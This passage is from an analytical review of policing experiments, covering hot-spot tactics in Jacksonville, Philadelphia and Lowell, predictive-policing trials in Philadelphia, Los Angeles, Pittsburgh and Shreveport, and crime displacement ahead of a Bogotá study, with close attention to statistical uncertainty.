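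In the 90 days after the problem-solving ended, recorded street violence at those places was 33 percent lower than expected from the trend at the control places. That is about 1.4 fewer incidents per hot spot, or 31 across all 22. Total violence and serious property crime also fell, but by amounts that chance could explain. At the patrolled places, violence fell by an estimated 4 to 20 percent, depending on the measure, according to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Micro Places* pages, a collection of research summaries. None of these falls was statistically significant, and the patrols had no lasting effect in the following 90 days. Taylor and colleagues suggest that police who use patrol might have officers rotate among several hot spots in a larger area instead of staying at one for long periods.

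The 33 percent figure is one of twelve comparisons for the problem-solving places, covering three categories of crime in two sets of records over two periods. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, and making twelve comparisons increases the likelihood that at least one will meet that standard by chance. CrimeSolutions, which rates programmes for the US Department of Justice, rated the Jacksonville programme "No Effects" because most outcomes showed no significant change. It kept the rating after a second review in 2021.

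The null result for patrol is no more certain. The experiment would have needed about 339 hot spots, four times as many as it had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-third fall in violence. It could easily have missed a real reduction of 15 or 20 percent.

According to CrimeSolutions, officers spent about 95 hours per hot spot per week on problem-solving, nearly twice the patrol figure, and the two groups also used different kinds of officer. Koper calculates that problem-solving also prevented more crime per officer-hour, so the extra hours probably don't fully explain its better results. But this calculation is based on the same few dozen incidents.

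One result against problem-solving is that calls to the police about violence rose by 29 percent in the areas 100 to 500 feet from the places where it was used. Some violence may have moved into those areas, or neighbours who saw the police at work may have become more willing to call them. Recorded incidents there did not rise, which fits the second explanation better.

### Philadelphia: three tactics at places chosen to suit them

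*Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that Philadelphia's police department ran with criminologists at Temple University. District captains drew the boundaries of 81 areas on a map of 2009 violent crime. Commanders then sorted the areas into three groups of 27, according to which tactic seemed to suit each one. Within each group, the researchers randomly picked 20 areas to receive the tactic and left seven under normal policing.

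Foot patrol was the simplest to start. Officers walked the area for at least eight hours a day, five days a week, for 12 weeks, nearly always in pairs and on a single shift. In the problem-oriented areas, ordinary patrol officers took one day of training, then worked through the SARA steps with help from a mentor at headquarters. They did this work between radio calls, which they still had to answer.

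Under offender-focused policing, an intelligence analyst and a team of officers drew up a list of people they thought were causing the violence in the area. A person had to have a history of violent offences and be the subject of current intelligence suggesting involvement in crime. The officers then gave these people extra attention, from small talk to serving an arrest warrant for a recent offence. Surveillance was the most common method, followed by aggressive patrol. The teams came from tactical squads with a reputation for being proactive, and they did not have to answer radio calls.

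The table shows the estimated change in recorded crime relative to the control areas while each tactic was running. In brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, which indicate how far off each estimate might be through chance.

| Tactic | All violent crime | Violent felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Foot patrol | −5% (−29 to +28) | +15% (−22 to +68) |
| Problem-oriented | +16% (−18 to +63) | +20% (−22 to +85) |
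| Offender-focused | −42% (−59 to −19) | −50% (−67 to −23) |

It is tempting to read down a column and conclude that offender focus is the best of the three, but the design does not allow this. Each estimate compares 20 treated areas with the seven control areas from the same group, and commanders had formed the groups by judging which tactic would suit which area. A captain might have proposed one corner for offender focus because the same few men committed most of the robberies there, and a busy shopping street for foot patrol. Each row therefore estimates the average effect of a tactic at places that commanders thought suitable for it:

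E[Y(tactic) − Y(0) | judged suitable for that tactic]

The offender-focused team might have achieved little on the shopping street. The tactics also ran at different times of year, since most foot patrols had started by mid-June and the last problem-oriented area started in November. Jacksonville, by contrast, grouped its 83 places only by their past level of violent street crime and then assigned tactics at random within each group, so its two tactics were tested in comparable places.

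Other figures in the same paper make the 42 percent less certain. To test for displacement, Groff and colleagues counted violent crimes in the offender-focused areas and found 268 in the 90 days before the tactic began and 522 while it ran. The tactic ran for at most 24 weeks in any area, so the rate was about 3.0 crimes a day before and at least 3.1 a day during. The seven control areas had 98 violent crimes in the earlier 90 days and 260 over the 36 weeks from late June to late February, or about 1.1 a day before and 1.0 during. On these counts, violence in the treated areas did not fall relative to the controls.

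The 42 percent comes from a regression that adjusts for the size of each area. The treated areas happened to be about twice as large as the controls on average (0.06 against 0.03 square miles), so they had much less violence per square mile before the experiment. That could account for much of the estimated effect. The regression also adjusts for season and staggered start dates, which this simple arithmetic does not, so the counts are a reason for caution but do not refute the result. The finding that crime also fell in the surrounding blocks has a similar weakness, because it compares counts from those blocks with control counts that cover a longer period.

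### Why the two cities disagree about problem-solving

The two departments did very different things under the name of problem-oriented policing.

| | Jacksonville | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | 60 officers and 4 analysts, full time | Patrol officers, between radio calls |
| Training | 3 days | 1 day, then occasional mentoring |
| Target | Street violence | Violence in just over half of the areas |
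| When researchers measured crime | During, and for 90 days after | During only |
| Violence relative to controls | 33% lower afterwards | No significant change |

Groff and colleagues describe the Philadelphia teams' analysis as relatively "shallow", criminologists' term for problem-solving that takes the problem at face value and goes quickly to a familiar response. The response included looking for known offenders at four places and foot patrol at three, so the three tactics overlapped.

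The forecast was also part of the trouble. The commanders had chosen places based on violence in 2009, but the experiment ran in the second half of 2010. When the problem-solving teams looked at recent figures, nearly half of them found that violence was no longer the main problem in their area. At least eight of the 20 turned to non-violent crime or complaints about quality of life. They may have reduced these problems, but the researchers counted only violent crime. A patrol car can be visible without an up-to-date diagnosis, but a team that studies a place will find out if the forecast is out of date and may then work on something that nobody is measuring.

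Groff and colleagues suggest that the effort in Philadelphia was diluted because its 81 areas averaged 0.044 square miles, more than twice the Jacksonville figure. This explanation fits foot patrol better than problem-solving, because the 20 areas that got problem-solving averaged only about 0.03 square miles. An earlier experiment in Philadelphia, with smaller beats and two shifts a day instead of one, found that foot patrol reduced violent crime by 23 percent. The officers in that experiment were rookies, and they increased pedestrian stops by 64 percent. The veterans who walked the beats in 2010 did not significantly increase their activity, and in eight areas they worked only the day shift, before the busiest hours. The two experiments therefore tested quite different kinds of foot patrol.

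Low statistical power is a weaker explanation for the problem-solving result. The researchers estimated that they had at least a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in violence from problem-solving, compared with 75 percent for foot patrol and 23 percent for offender focus. With a 50 percent chance of detection, failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that there was none. But the confidence interval is more informative, and it excludes any fall larger than 18 percent. If the unequal sizes of the areas distorted this estimate too, they probably made problem-solving look worse than it was, because the treated areas were smaller than their controls.

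The timing of the measurements may matter as much as the effort. Jacksonville's 33 percent fall came in the 90 days after the officers finished, when new lights and changed management could still have an effect. Philadelphia's researchers compared the problem-solving areas with their controls only during the work. A slow effect that needs full-time staff would fit both cities' results. To test this, a department would have to assign staffing levels at random and keep counting crimes after the teams left.

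### Lowell: which part of the work reduced crime

Problem-oriented policing can include anything from a new street lamp to an arrest, so a police chief who wants to copy a successful programme needs to know which parts mattered. Braga and Bond (2008), in *Policing Crime and Disorder Hot Spots*, tried to find out with an experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, a city of about 105,000 people. They matched 34 hot spots into 17 pairs and flipped a coin to decide which of each pair would get a year of extra attention, starting in September 2005. These hot spots covered 2.7 percent of the city and produced 23.5 percent of its calls about crime and disorder. Captains had to account for their hot spots at monthly meetings, where the superintendent praised them if calls were falling and questioned them closely if not.

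The captains used three kinds of action. They changed the physical or business environment at all 17 places, taking an average of 4.4 measures at each, such as securing vacant lots, demolishing abandoned buildings, adding lights and cameras or inspecting disorderly bars. They added social services at 12 places, such as finding shelter for homeless people. Officers also cracked down on minor offences at every place by dispersing loiterers, arresting people for drinking in public and carrying out stop and frisk. Misdemeanour arrests at the treated places rose by 17.7 percent, from 12.9 to 15.2 a week.

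Braga and Bond compared calls to the police in the six months before the Lowell programme with those in the six months after it. Relative to the control places, total calls fell by 19.8 percent, robbery calls by 41.8 percent, burglary calls by 35.5 percent and non-domestic assault calls by 34.2 percent. Observers who did not know which places the police had treated also looked for visible disorder. CrimeSolutions, which rates the programme "Effective", reports that disorderly behaviour such as public drinking fell at 14 of the 17 treated places, and physical disorder such as litter and graffiti at 13.

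To divide the effect among the three kinds of action, the researchers used mediation analysis. For each kind, they estimated two quantities:

- a: how much more of that action the treated places got than the control places
- b: how much calls fell with each additional unit of that action, among places with the same treatment status and the same amount of the other actions

The product a × b is the estimated part of the reduction due to that kind of action. It was largest for changes to the environment, followed by misdemeanour arrests and then social services. If these estimates are right, a city could make fewer arrests and keep most of the benefit.

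But the coin flips ensure a fair comparison only for a, because chance decided which places got the programme. Within the programme, the captains decided how many lights or arrests each place got, so b could reflect their choices. If captains put most of their repairs into places with cooperative landlords, where crime would have fallen anyway, the repairs would look more effective than they were. With 34 places, the method has little chance of distinguishing the effect of what the police did from the effect of where they chose to do it.

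Preliminary figures from Jacksonville differ from Lowell's. Koper compared problem-solving places by the work officers did there, and estimates that investigation and patrol enforcement reduced violence by up to 76 percent, building-code enforcement and nuisance abatement by up to 68 percent, and the kind of changes that did best in Lowell by up to 19 percent. As in Lowell, officers chose their own activities, so these figures have the same weakness. Until a department assigns the parts of a programme at random, the claim that repairs do more than arrests is a reasonable guess based on one small city.

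### Reviews of problem-oriented policing

The most recent systematic review is more favourable to problem-oriented policing than the Philadelphia result. Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues (2020), in *Problem‐oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder*, combined 34 studies published up to 2018 (28 from the United States, five from the United Kingdom and one from Canada). On average, crime and disorder were 33.8 percent lower with problem-oriented policing than in the comparison areas or groups, and the estimate favoured problem-solving in 31 of the studies. The similarity to Jacksonville's 33 percent is a coincidence, because the review averages very different outcomes, including burglaries, calls from motels and repeat offending by people on probation.

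Only nine of the 34 studies were randomised experiments, and these found smaller effects. The average also shrank when the reviewers corrected for publication bias, the tendency for studies with disappointing results to go unpublished. Many of the non-randomised studies compare a place that the police chose because crime was unusually high with places where it was not, and crime often falls after a peak whatever the police do. So 33.8 percent is probably too high for a department to plan on. In one of the more recent randomised trials, in St. Louis County, Missouri, monthly calls to the police at the problem-solving places fell from 92.4 to 85.1, or 8 percent, with no significant fall at the control places.

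Most of the studies are also limited in the same way as the two city experiments, because the treated places got extra police attention as well as problem-solving, while the comparison places got neither. An older experiment on drug markets in Jersey City came closer to isolating the method. Similar numbers of detectives worked in both groups of places. In one group they made arrests without much of a system, while in the other they analysed each place and worked with landlords and regulators. Calls about disorder rose less at the places with analysis, but the method made no difference to calls about violence or property crime.

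The review found implementation difficulties in 23 of the 34 studies, though most were minor. The Atlanta project was short of staff throughout because many officers took postponed leave when it began. In a separate article, Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues report preliminary signs that problem-solving has larger effects when the response is broader and involves more partner organisations, and when the target is property crime or disorder. If that is right, Philadelphia used problem-solving under poor conditions, with part-time teams and violent crime as the target. The review also found that problem-solving had little effect on fear of crime or on how legitimate people considered the police, although few studies measured either.

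### Stops, arrests and voting in Jacksonville

The crime figures don't measure the burden a tactic places on residents. Naftel used Jacksonville's dispatch records, which log what officers do hour by hour, to compare the two tactics with normal policing over the 90 days. Directed patrol produced an average of 28 additional stops, citations and arrests per hot spot, an increase of about 150 percent. Problem-solving produced five, which was not statistically different from zero, although it used more officer-hours. Across its 21 hot spots, patrol therefore led to nearly 600 additional coercive encounters, while any reduction in violence was too small or too uncertain for the experiment to detect. Lowell's programme, also called problem-solving, did increase arrests, so the low figure in Jacksonville probably reflects the instruction to avoid enforcement and the choice of officers.

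Naftel then asked whether these differences affected how residents took part in politics. Earlier research had found that people whom the police stop or arrest become less likely to vote, which suggested that directed patrol might reduce turnout. The study matched voting records to the hot spots and followed 10,234 residents who had registered to vote before the 2008 election, about three-quarters of them Black. It compared turnout in three elections between August 2010 and April 2011, one to two years after the experiment.

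Turnout rose under both tactics. In the 2011 local election, it was 2.8 percentage points higher in the patrolled hot spots than in the control ones, and 3.3 points higher in the problem-solving ones. Overall turnout there was 29.7 percent. In the 2010 primary, the increases were 2.5 and 1.8 points. Estimates for the November 2010 general election were similar in size but not statistically significant. The difference between the two tactics was not statistically significant either, and the increase came almost entirely from the hot spots that had the most crime beforehand.

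Naftel argues that residents responded more to the visible presence of the police, which reassured them, than to what the officers did. Some evidence fits this. The study found no protests against the police in local newspapers, no swing against the incumbent sheriff and no increase in nervous calls about minor matters. In Lowell, too, residents noticed more police in the area but did not report that officers had changed their manner or methods.

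The increase in turnout is some evidence against the assumption that heavy patrol must alienate a neighbourhood, but it tells us little about the people officers stopped. The analysis would miss any who lived elsewhere or were not registered to vote. Turnout is also a poor measure of harm, since a person can resent being searched and still vote. The increase is surprisingly large for 90 days of extra policing, exceeding the effect of many get-out-the-vote campaigns. Naftel tested whether later police activity could explain it and found no sign that it did, but the result comes from one city and needs repeating before a department relies on it.

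### What offender focus did to the people on the lists

In Philadelphia's offender-focused areas, the most relevant harms are those to the people police put on the lists, and Groff and colleagues report no outcomes for them. Officers recorded whom they were targeting and how often they questioned them, but the published results do not include how many people were on the lists, how many the police arrested or what happened to those who had done nothing new. In some districts, the teams showed the listed people's photographs on television screens at roll-call so that every officer in the district would recognise them.

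The researchers argue that focusing on known offenders places less of a burden on everyone else. They found no significant difference in the number of pedestrian and car stops between treated and control areas, and reasoned that officers with a list of names have less need to stop people at random. Residents surveyed in the experimental areas supported a focus on repeat offenders. If the reasoning is right, the tactic shifts the burden of policing from many passers-by to a few people, some of whom commit much of the violence.

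Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how accurate the lists were. A map of past violence identifies places, not people, so the tactic needs a second prediction about which individuals will commit the next crimes. In Philadelphia, analysts and officers made that prediction from criminal records and intelligence, and the experiment did not test how often they were wrong. A mistake could put someone who had given up crime under surveillance for months.

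It is also unclear how the tactic reduced violence, if it did. People on a list might commit fewer crimes because they know the police are watching or because they are in jail. Older evaluations of repeat-offender units in Washington, D.C., and Phoenix found that the people the units targeted were more likely to be arrested, and to receive longer sentences, than offenders under standard policing. Neither study measured the effect on overall crime.

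## One crime forecast, three police responses: Philadelphia, 2015–2016

Philadelphia's 2010 experiment could not show which of its three tactics worked best, because commanders had picked the places to suit each one. Five years later, the same police department and researchers from Temple University avoided this problem by randomly assigning each police district a response to forecasts from the same software, HunchLab. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, estimate that dedicated marked police cars reduced property crime in the target areas by 31 percent, while the other two responses had no measurable effect. But the areas had so little crime that the difference could easily be due to chance.

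### Three squares in every district

HunchLab, built by the Philadelphia company Azavea, divided the city into squares 500 feet on a side, each a little larger than a city block. It could draw on several years of crime records, the time of day and year, the distance to places such as schools and hospitals, and census figures such as household income. The program fit a simple model of which squares would have a crime, then added several hundred more models, each correcting the mistakes of those before it. It used the result to estimate the number of crimes in each square and flagged the squares with the highest estimates.

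For the experiment, the researchers made two changes that reduced HunchLab's accuracy. They had it flag exactly three squares a day in every district, however little crime the district had. They also had it vary its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that going back to the same place day after day was boring.

Philadelphia has 22 police districts. The researchers left out the airport and the district with the least serious crime problem, ranked the other 20 by crime, income and racial composition, and divided the ranking into five groups of four. Within each group, they randomly gave one district each of these conditions:

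- **Awareness:** officers heard at roll-call where the squares were and paid attention to them when they had time.
- **Marked car:** officers also heard about the squares at roll-call, and a marked car with one or two uniformed officers patrolled them for the whole shift, with no duty to answer calls from elsewhere.
- **Unmarked car:** the same, but in an unmarked car and often in plain clothes.
- **Control:** nobody in the district could see the forecasts, and policing went on as usual.

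The first phase targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. in the summer of 2015. After a break, partly to let the police prepare for a visit by Pope Francis, the researchers randomly reassigned the districts. The second phase targeted homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m. from November 2015 to January 2016.

The marked and unmarked cars are the cleanest comparison, because they involved similar amounts of police time and differed mainly in how visible the police were. The marked car and the roll-call briefing differed in both police time and visibility.

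Researchers rode along on 101 shifts and found that officers could not stay inside a square, partly because many streets are one-way. The researchers therefore counted crime in a larger "treatment area" made up of the three squares and every square touching them. Even so, in the property phase there were only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift when at least half of the observed cars were working in these areas.

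### How accurate the forecasts were

The fairest test of the forecasts comes from the control districts, because nobody there was acting on them. During the property phase, these districts had 489 property crimes during the experiment's hours. Of these, 68 (13.9 percent) fell in the treatment areas, which covered an average of 6.8 percent of each district.

The *prediction accuracy index* compares these two percentages:

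PAI = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged area, N the number in the whole district, and a and A are the sizes of the flagged area and the district. Squares picked at random would score about 1 on average. The treatment areas score 13.9 ÷ 6.8, or about 2, so they had about twice as much crime as expected from their size alone. No method could have done well every day, because a control district had no property crime on about 40 percent of shifts.

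Ratcliffe and colleagues calculated the index for the three squares alone, excluding days without crime, and report averages between 8 and 25 for the five control districts. Those averages are hard to reconcile with later figures from two of the same researchers. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) report that the squares in the control districts had a property crime on 15 of 450 shifts, or 3.3 percent. The three squares made up roughly 1 percent of a district, so about 15 crimes out of 489 would give an index of about 3. The software did better than chance by either calculation, but the later figures imply that about 97 percent of property crimes happened outside the squares.

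### What each response achieved

The table shows how much crime the treatment areas had under each response, relative to the control districts.

| Response | Property crime | 95% interval for property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |
| Marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |

The researchers used Bayesian statistics, so each interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true effect, given the data and the model. All three intervals for property crime include zero and overlap almost entirely. For violence, the paper gives intervals for a related measure, the odds that a treatment area would have at least one violent crime in a week. For the marked car treatment, the interval runs from less than half to four and a half times the odds in the control districts.

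In the eight hours after the marked car left, property crime was about 40 percent less likely than in the control districts, but this difference was not statistically significant either. If thieves had just waited for the car to leave, property crime would have been more likely in those hours.

A visible police car may deter some thieves. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study that asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past in a short time. Of these, 23 percent said they would give up for the day, but 63 percent said they would commit the crime at another time or place, which would not reduce crime overall. Officers suspected that residents had come to recognise the unmarked cars, since the same few models kept circling the same few streets.

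The researchers had no explanation for the higher violent-crime counts and warned against reading much into them.

### Large percentages of small numbers

A treatment area in a control district had about one property crime a week during the experimental shift. A 31 percent reduction therefore means about one fewer crime every three weeks in each district, or roughly 20 fewer over the summer across the five marked-car districts.

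Counts this small vary a lot by chance. If crimes happen independently, a count that averages 68 will typically be about 8 higher or lower in a given summer. The violent-crime phase had 24 crimes in the control areas, and a count with that average typically varies by about 5, or 20 percent. The districts also differed before any intervention. One control district had 8 property crimes in its treatment area and another had 22. With five districts per response, random assignment could by chance produce a large difference between the groups.

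For the three squares alone, Taylor and Ratcliffe report that marked cars reduced the share of shifts with a property crime from 3.3 to 1.3 percent. They describe this as a 60 percent reduction, but it is a difference between 15 shifts and 6. They calculate that even if the effect was real, the experiment had only a 14 percent chance of detecting it.

The title of their paper refers to the papal visit, which had limited how long the property phase could run. They found that a longer phase would not have solved the problem, because doubling its length would have left the chance of detecting an effect at 14 percent. Giving a marked car to 15 districts instead of to five would have raised it to 24 percent. Making the target areas much larger was the only single change that helped enough. A standard calculation suggested that the areas would need to be 15 times larger, while simulations using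 the experiment's own data suggested that five times larger would be enough. But larger areas would expose more residents to extra policing. Smaller squares allow more precise forecasts but make it harder to find out whether responding to those forecasts works.

### A modest success or a failure?

Ratcliffe and colleagues describe the evidence for marked cars as "modest", which is fair, and tell police commanders to weigh the limited gains against the cost of the officers. They also place the property crime result "among the first positive robust empirical findings" on a tactic tied to predictive policing. That is too strong, because their own estimates leave about a one-in-five chance that the marked cars did not reduce property crime.

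Taylor and Ratcliffe later added a graph of weekly property crime across whole districts. Crime fell below its expected range that summer only in the marked-car districts. But the dip began before the patrols did, perhaps because of how Taylor and Ratcliffe smoothed the data, and they call the graph exploratory. According to the original paper, the reductions were probably too small to affect district totals.

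CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective", meaning it is unlikely to achieve its aims. According to its summary, marked cars reduced property crime by 46 percent but increased violent crime by 24 percent, and the awareness response increased violent crime by 56 percent, all statistically significant effects. Ratcliffe and colleagues found none of these effects to be statistically significant, and their 46 percent estimate is for the eight hours after the patrol, not the patrol itself. Without those errors, the case for the rating is weak, because the results are too uncertain to show whether the patrols worked.

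The rating also does not evaluate the software itself. The control districts had neither forecasts nor dedicated cars, so the experiment could not show whether a marked car is more effective in HunchLab's squares than in places an experienced sergeant would choose.

### The same patrols with a different forecast

An earlier trial in Los Angeles reversed the design by keeping the patrols the same and varying the forecast. A crime analyst and an algorithm each drew a map for the day's patrols in three police divisions, and officers received one of the two at random (Mohler, Short and colleagues, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Both maps had 20 boxes per shift, about the size of HunchLab's squares, and looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They were to use their spare time to "get in the box", with whatever tactics they preferred.

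Like PredPol's, the algorithm adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It estimates the rate of crime in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's long-term rate, based on the previous year. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box. Each one, at time tᵢ, raises the risk, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime triggers θ further crimes.

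The algorithm was more accurate than the analysts. The researchers scored each map on days when officers were using the other one, so that patrols would not affect the test. In the Southwest division, the boxes on the algorithm's map contained 4.7 percent of the targeted property crimes, and those on the analyst's map contained 2.1 percent. In Maidstone, in the English county of Kent, where officers saw neither map, the figures were 9.8 percent for the algorithm and 6.8 percent for the analyst.

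The prediction accuracy index can compare two forecasts for the same place, but it is a poor guide to whether one city's forecasts are better than another's. In these tests, the same algorithm scored 3.5 in Southwest and 85 in Maidstone, largely because Maidstone's police district is more than ten times larger and the boxes covered only about 0.1 percent of it.

Mohler and colleagues also report that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent. This figure compares an average amount of patrol with no patrol, not the algorithm with the analysts. It comes from a regression of each division's daily crime on the minutes officers spent in the boxes:

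crimes = μ + β × patrol minutes + error

Patrols guided by the algorithm's map were associated with about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes, compared with about 0.5 fewer for patrols guided by the analysts' maps. Only the algorithm's estimate was statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

Another problem is that the researchers randomised the map but not the patrol time. On days with more crime, officers have less spare time to patrol the boxes, so crime and patrol minutes could move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing. Comparing days by the map officers used avoids this problem, and the difference in crime is small. The Foothill division had 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day.

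The trial is good evidence that the algorithm predicted the location of more crimes than the analysts did, but not that using it prevented more. The algorithm's boxes contained twice the share of crime that the analysts' boxes did, but about 95 percent still happened outside them, so patrols confined to the boxes could have only a limited effect on a division's total. Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, and three others were on its advisory board.

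### Short visits on foot in Pittsburgh

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested forecasts combined with a response that the police department had defined in advance. For a year from November 2017, Pittsburgh's police received a weekly list of 36 squares, each 500 feet on a side, which together covered 0.5 percent of the city. Officers were to visit during quiet periods, talk to residents and avoid cracking down on minor offences. They could drive through or park and walk. Each square received an average of 35.5 minutes of visits per day.

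Half of the squares were "chronic" hot spots, chosen by averaging the past year's violent crime. This method did better than nine more complicated ones at picking the small share of the city that police can realistically patrol. The other half were "temporary" hot spots, where a neural network predicted a rise above the usual level. Over the year, the temporary squares spread patrols across 9 percent of the city, compared with 1.8 percent for the chronic ones.

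For comparison, the researchers split each of the city's six police zones in two. The halves took turns, week by week, having their hot spots sent to the police. The software also picked squares in the other half, but officers never saw them. The squares sent to police had 24 fewer serious violent crimes over the year than the unseen ones (about 71 against 95), a reduction of 25.3 percent. If the crimes happened independently, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in sixteen, so the raw counts are suggestive but not conclusive. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found stronger statistical evidence in a regression, where squares with more patrols had fewer crimes. Violent crime fell slightly in the squares next to the patrolled ones, so there was no sign that it had moved there.

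Foot visits were associated with significantly less violence at both kinds of hot spot, while car visits had no detectable benefit. The researchers suggest dropping car patrols, but officers chose when to walk, and a foot visit was expected to last about 15 minutes, compared with five for a car visit. The researchers found no sign that officers had made more visits to the squares that were more violent when unpatrolled. This makes the result more credible, but something else about the places or times where officers chose to walk could still explain it. The result does not contradict the possible benefit of marked cars in Philadelphia, where the cars stayed much longer and the apparent reduction was in property crime.

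Officers made more than 24,000 visits, and the department's analysts counted only four arrests during a visit or in the half hour after it, two for minor drug offences and two after emergency calls about domestic disputes. A forecast of violence can send officers to a place thousands of times without producing many arrests, if the department tells them what kind of visit it wants. But the count does not include stops or searches, and the study did not measure residents' opinions of the patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say that a city would need to study the effect on relations with the police and other possible harms before adopting such a programme.

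### The response that Shreveport never agreed on

The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, produced its forecasts as planned but did not carry out its response as planned. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial, which ran from June to December 2012. Three districts received maps of squares where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month, plus money for overtime patrols there. Three similar districts also ran extra patrols, but at places where crimes had recently clustered, so the map was meant to be the main difference between the two groups.

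The model ranked squares usefully, but its probabilities were far too high. A square was red if its predicted chance of crime was above 60 percent. When the department tested the model on 2011 data, only 25 percent of red squares had a crime in the month. Officers also noticed that the red squares hardly changed from month to month, and some said they already knew where the hot spots were.

District and department leaders were supposed to meet every month to agree on what officers would do in the squares, but the meetings never took place. The department's analysts had no authority to tell district commanders how to use the forecasts, and the two commanders involved made different choices.

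| | Districts A and B | District C |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Two, with two officers each | Two, with one officer each |
| Routine calls | Not answered | Answered |
| Focus | People breaking minor laws, especially those with serious records | Truancy and drugs |
| What officers asked about | Local property crime | Local drug crime |
| Officer-hours | 4,062 in two districts | 1,171 in one district |

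In districts A and B, officers let most people off with a warning and asked whether they knew anything about recent thefts. They arrested those with warrants or serious records. Some officers thought this had improved relations with residents, who began to wave at patrol cars, but RAND did not survey the residents. Officers in all three districts recorded 786 interviews with people stopped for seeming suspicious.

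Officer-hours also fell, from 1,149 in June to 351 in December. Holidays, illness and injuries left fewer officers available in districts A and B. In district C, officers preferred other overtime work, and few of the available cars had air conditioning during the Louisiana summer.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the predictive maps and 24 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Evidence-Based Policing Matrix lists the trial as rigorous, with no evidence of an effect. RAND suggests three possible reasons: the trial was too small, the department did not carry out the plan, or the plan was inadequate. During the first four months, when officers put in the most hours, property crime in districts A and B was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts. RAND chose this period and these districts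 after seeing how the trial had gone, so the result is a reason to test that approach again, not evidence that it worked. RAND recommends that in any new trial of predictive maps, both groups use the same specified response with the same effort, so that only the map differs.

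## Police patrols and city services in Bogotá, and whether crime moved

A city can correctly forecast crime on a street and prevent it there without becoming any safer, if the crime moves to other streets. This risk may depend on the response. A patrol car makes stealing riskier on one street while it is there, leaving the thief free to steal elsewhere, but jailing the thief prevents him from stealing on any street.

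In a 2016 experiment, Bogotá doubled police patrols on some high-crime streets and sent cleaning and lighting crews to others, while researchers tracked crime on tens of thousands of nearby streets. Neither measure on its own clearly reduced crime. The researchers' best estimate is that crime rose more on nearby streets than it fell on the treated ones, but this is very uncertain.

### Measuring displacement

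A common measure is the *weighted displacement quotient*, which the criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson introduced in 2003. It compares crime in a treated area A, a surrounding buffer B and a control area C, before (0) and after (1) the response:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city. In this invented example, crime falls by 10 percent in the control area, so it should have fallen by 10 percent in the other two areas as well.

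| | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated area A | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Buffer B | 200 | 195 | 180 |
| Control area C | 1,000 | 900 | |

The treated area (A) has 30 fewer crimes than expected, and the buffer (B) has 15 more than expected, although its count fell. The quotient is (0.217 − 0.200) ÷ (0.067 − 0.100) = −0.5, meaning that displacement cancelled half of the benefit. A quotient of −1 means that displacement cancelled all of the benefit, and a quotient below −1 means that the response left the two areas together with more crime than expected. A positive quotient means that crime fell in the buffer too, which is called diffusion of benefits. The quotient is only meaningful if the response reduced crime in A, and it depends on where the researcher draws the edge of B.

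It also doesn't account for chance, and displaced crime can spread so thinly that it is hard to detect. Santiago Tobón, one of the Bogotá researchers, gave an example in a *Priority Theme Spotlight* interview with Méndez Beck. Suppose police treat 50 hot spots that had 10 crimes each, and all 500 crimes disappear from them. If each hot spot has 20 neighbouring streets and the crimes spread evenly across them, each street gains only half a crime. The fall of 10 per hot spot is obvious, but the rise on neighbouring streets is easily lost in normal variation. A researcher might report no significant displacement even though all 500 crimes had moved.

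### The evidence that benefits spread

Most studies of hot-spot policing were designed to measure crime at the treated places, and looked at neighbouring areas only secondarily. *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017), an early draft of the Bogotá study, cites one exception, a 2006 study by David Weisburd and colleagues that was designed to measure displacement from places with drug dealing and prostitution in Jersey City, New Jersey. The Jersey City study found signs that the benefits of policing had spread to the surrounding areas.

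A 2011 meta-analysis of 16 studies of policing focused on particular places also found that, on balance, crime was more likely to fall in nearby areas (diffusion) than to move there (displacement). The largest review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant, both overall and in the randomised experiments, where it was smaller. In studies that measured crime nearby, diffusion was more likely than displacement.

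One explanation is that offenders depend on features of a place that they cannot find next door. Braga and colleagues give the example of a drug market on a poorly lit corner near a busy road, with an abandoned building where dealers can hide their stock. The next corner may have neither the passing customers nor the building. If so, changing the building or the lighting could end a market that repeated arrests had not.

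The review is limited evidence for this optimism. Only 27 of its studies were randomised experiments, 51 were from the United States, and its search ended in February 2017. It lists the Bogotá study among several recent ones with less favourable results, because an early version of that study had found modest displacement.

### What Bogotá did

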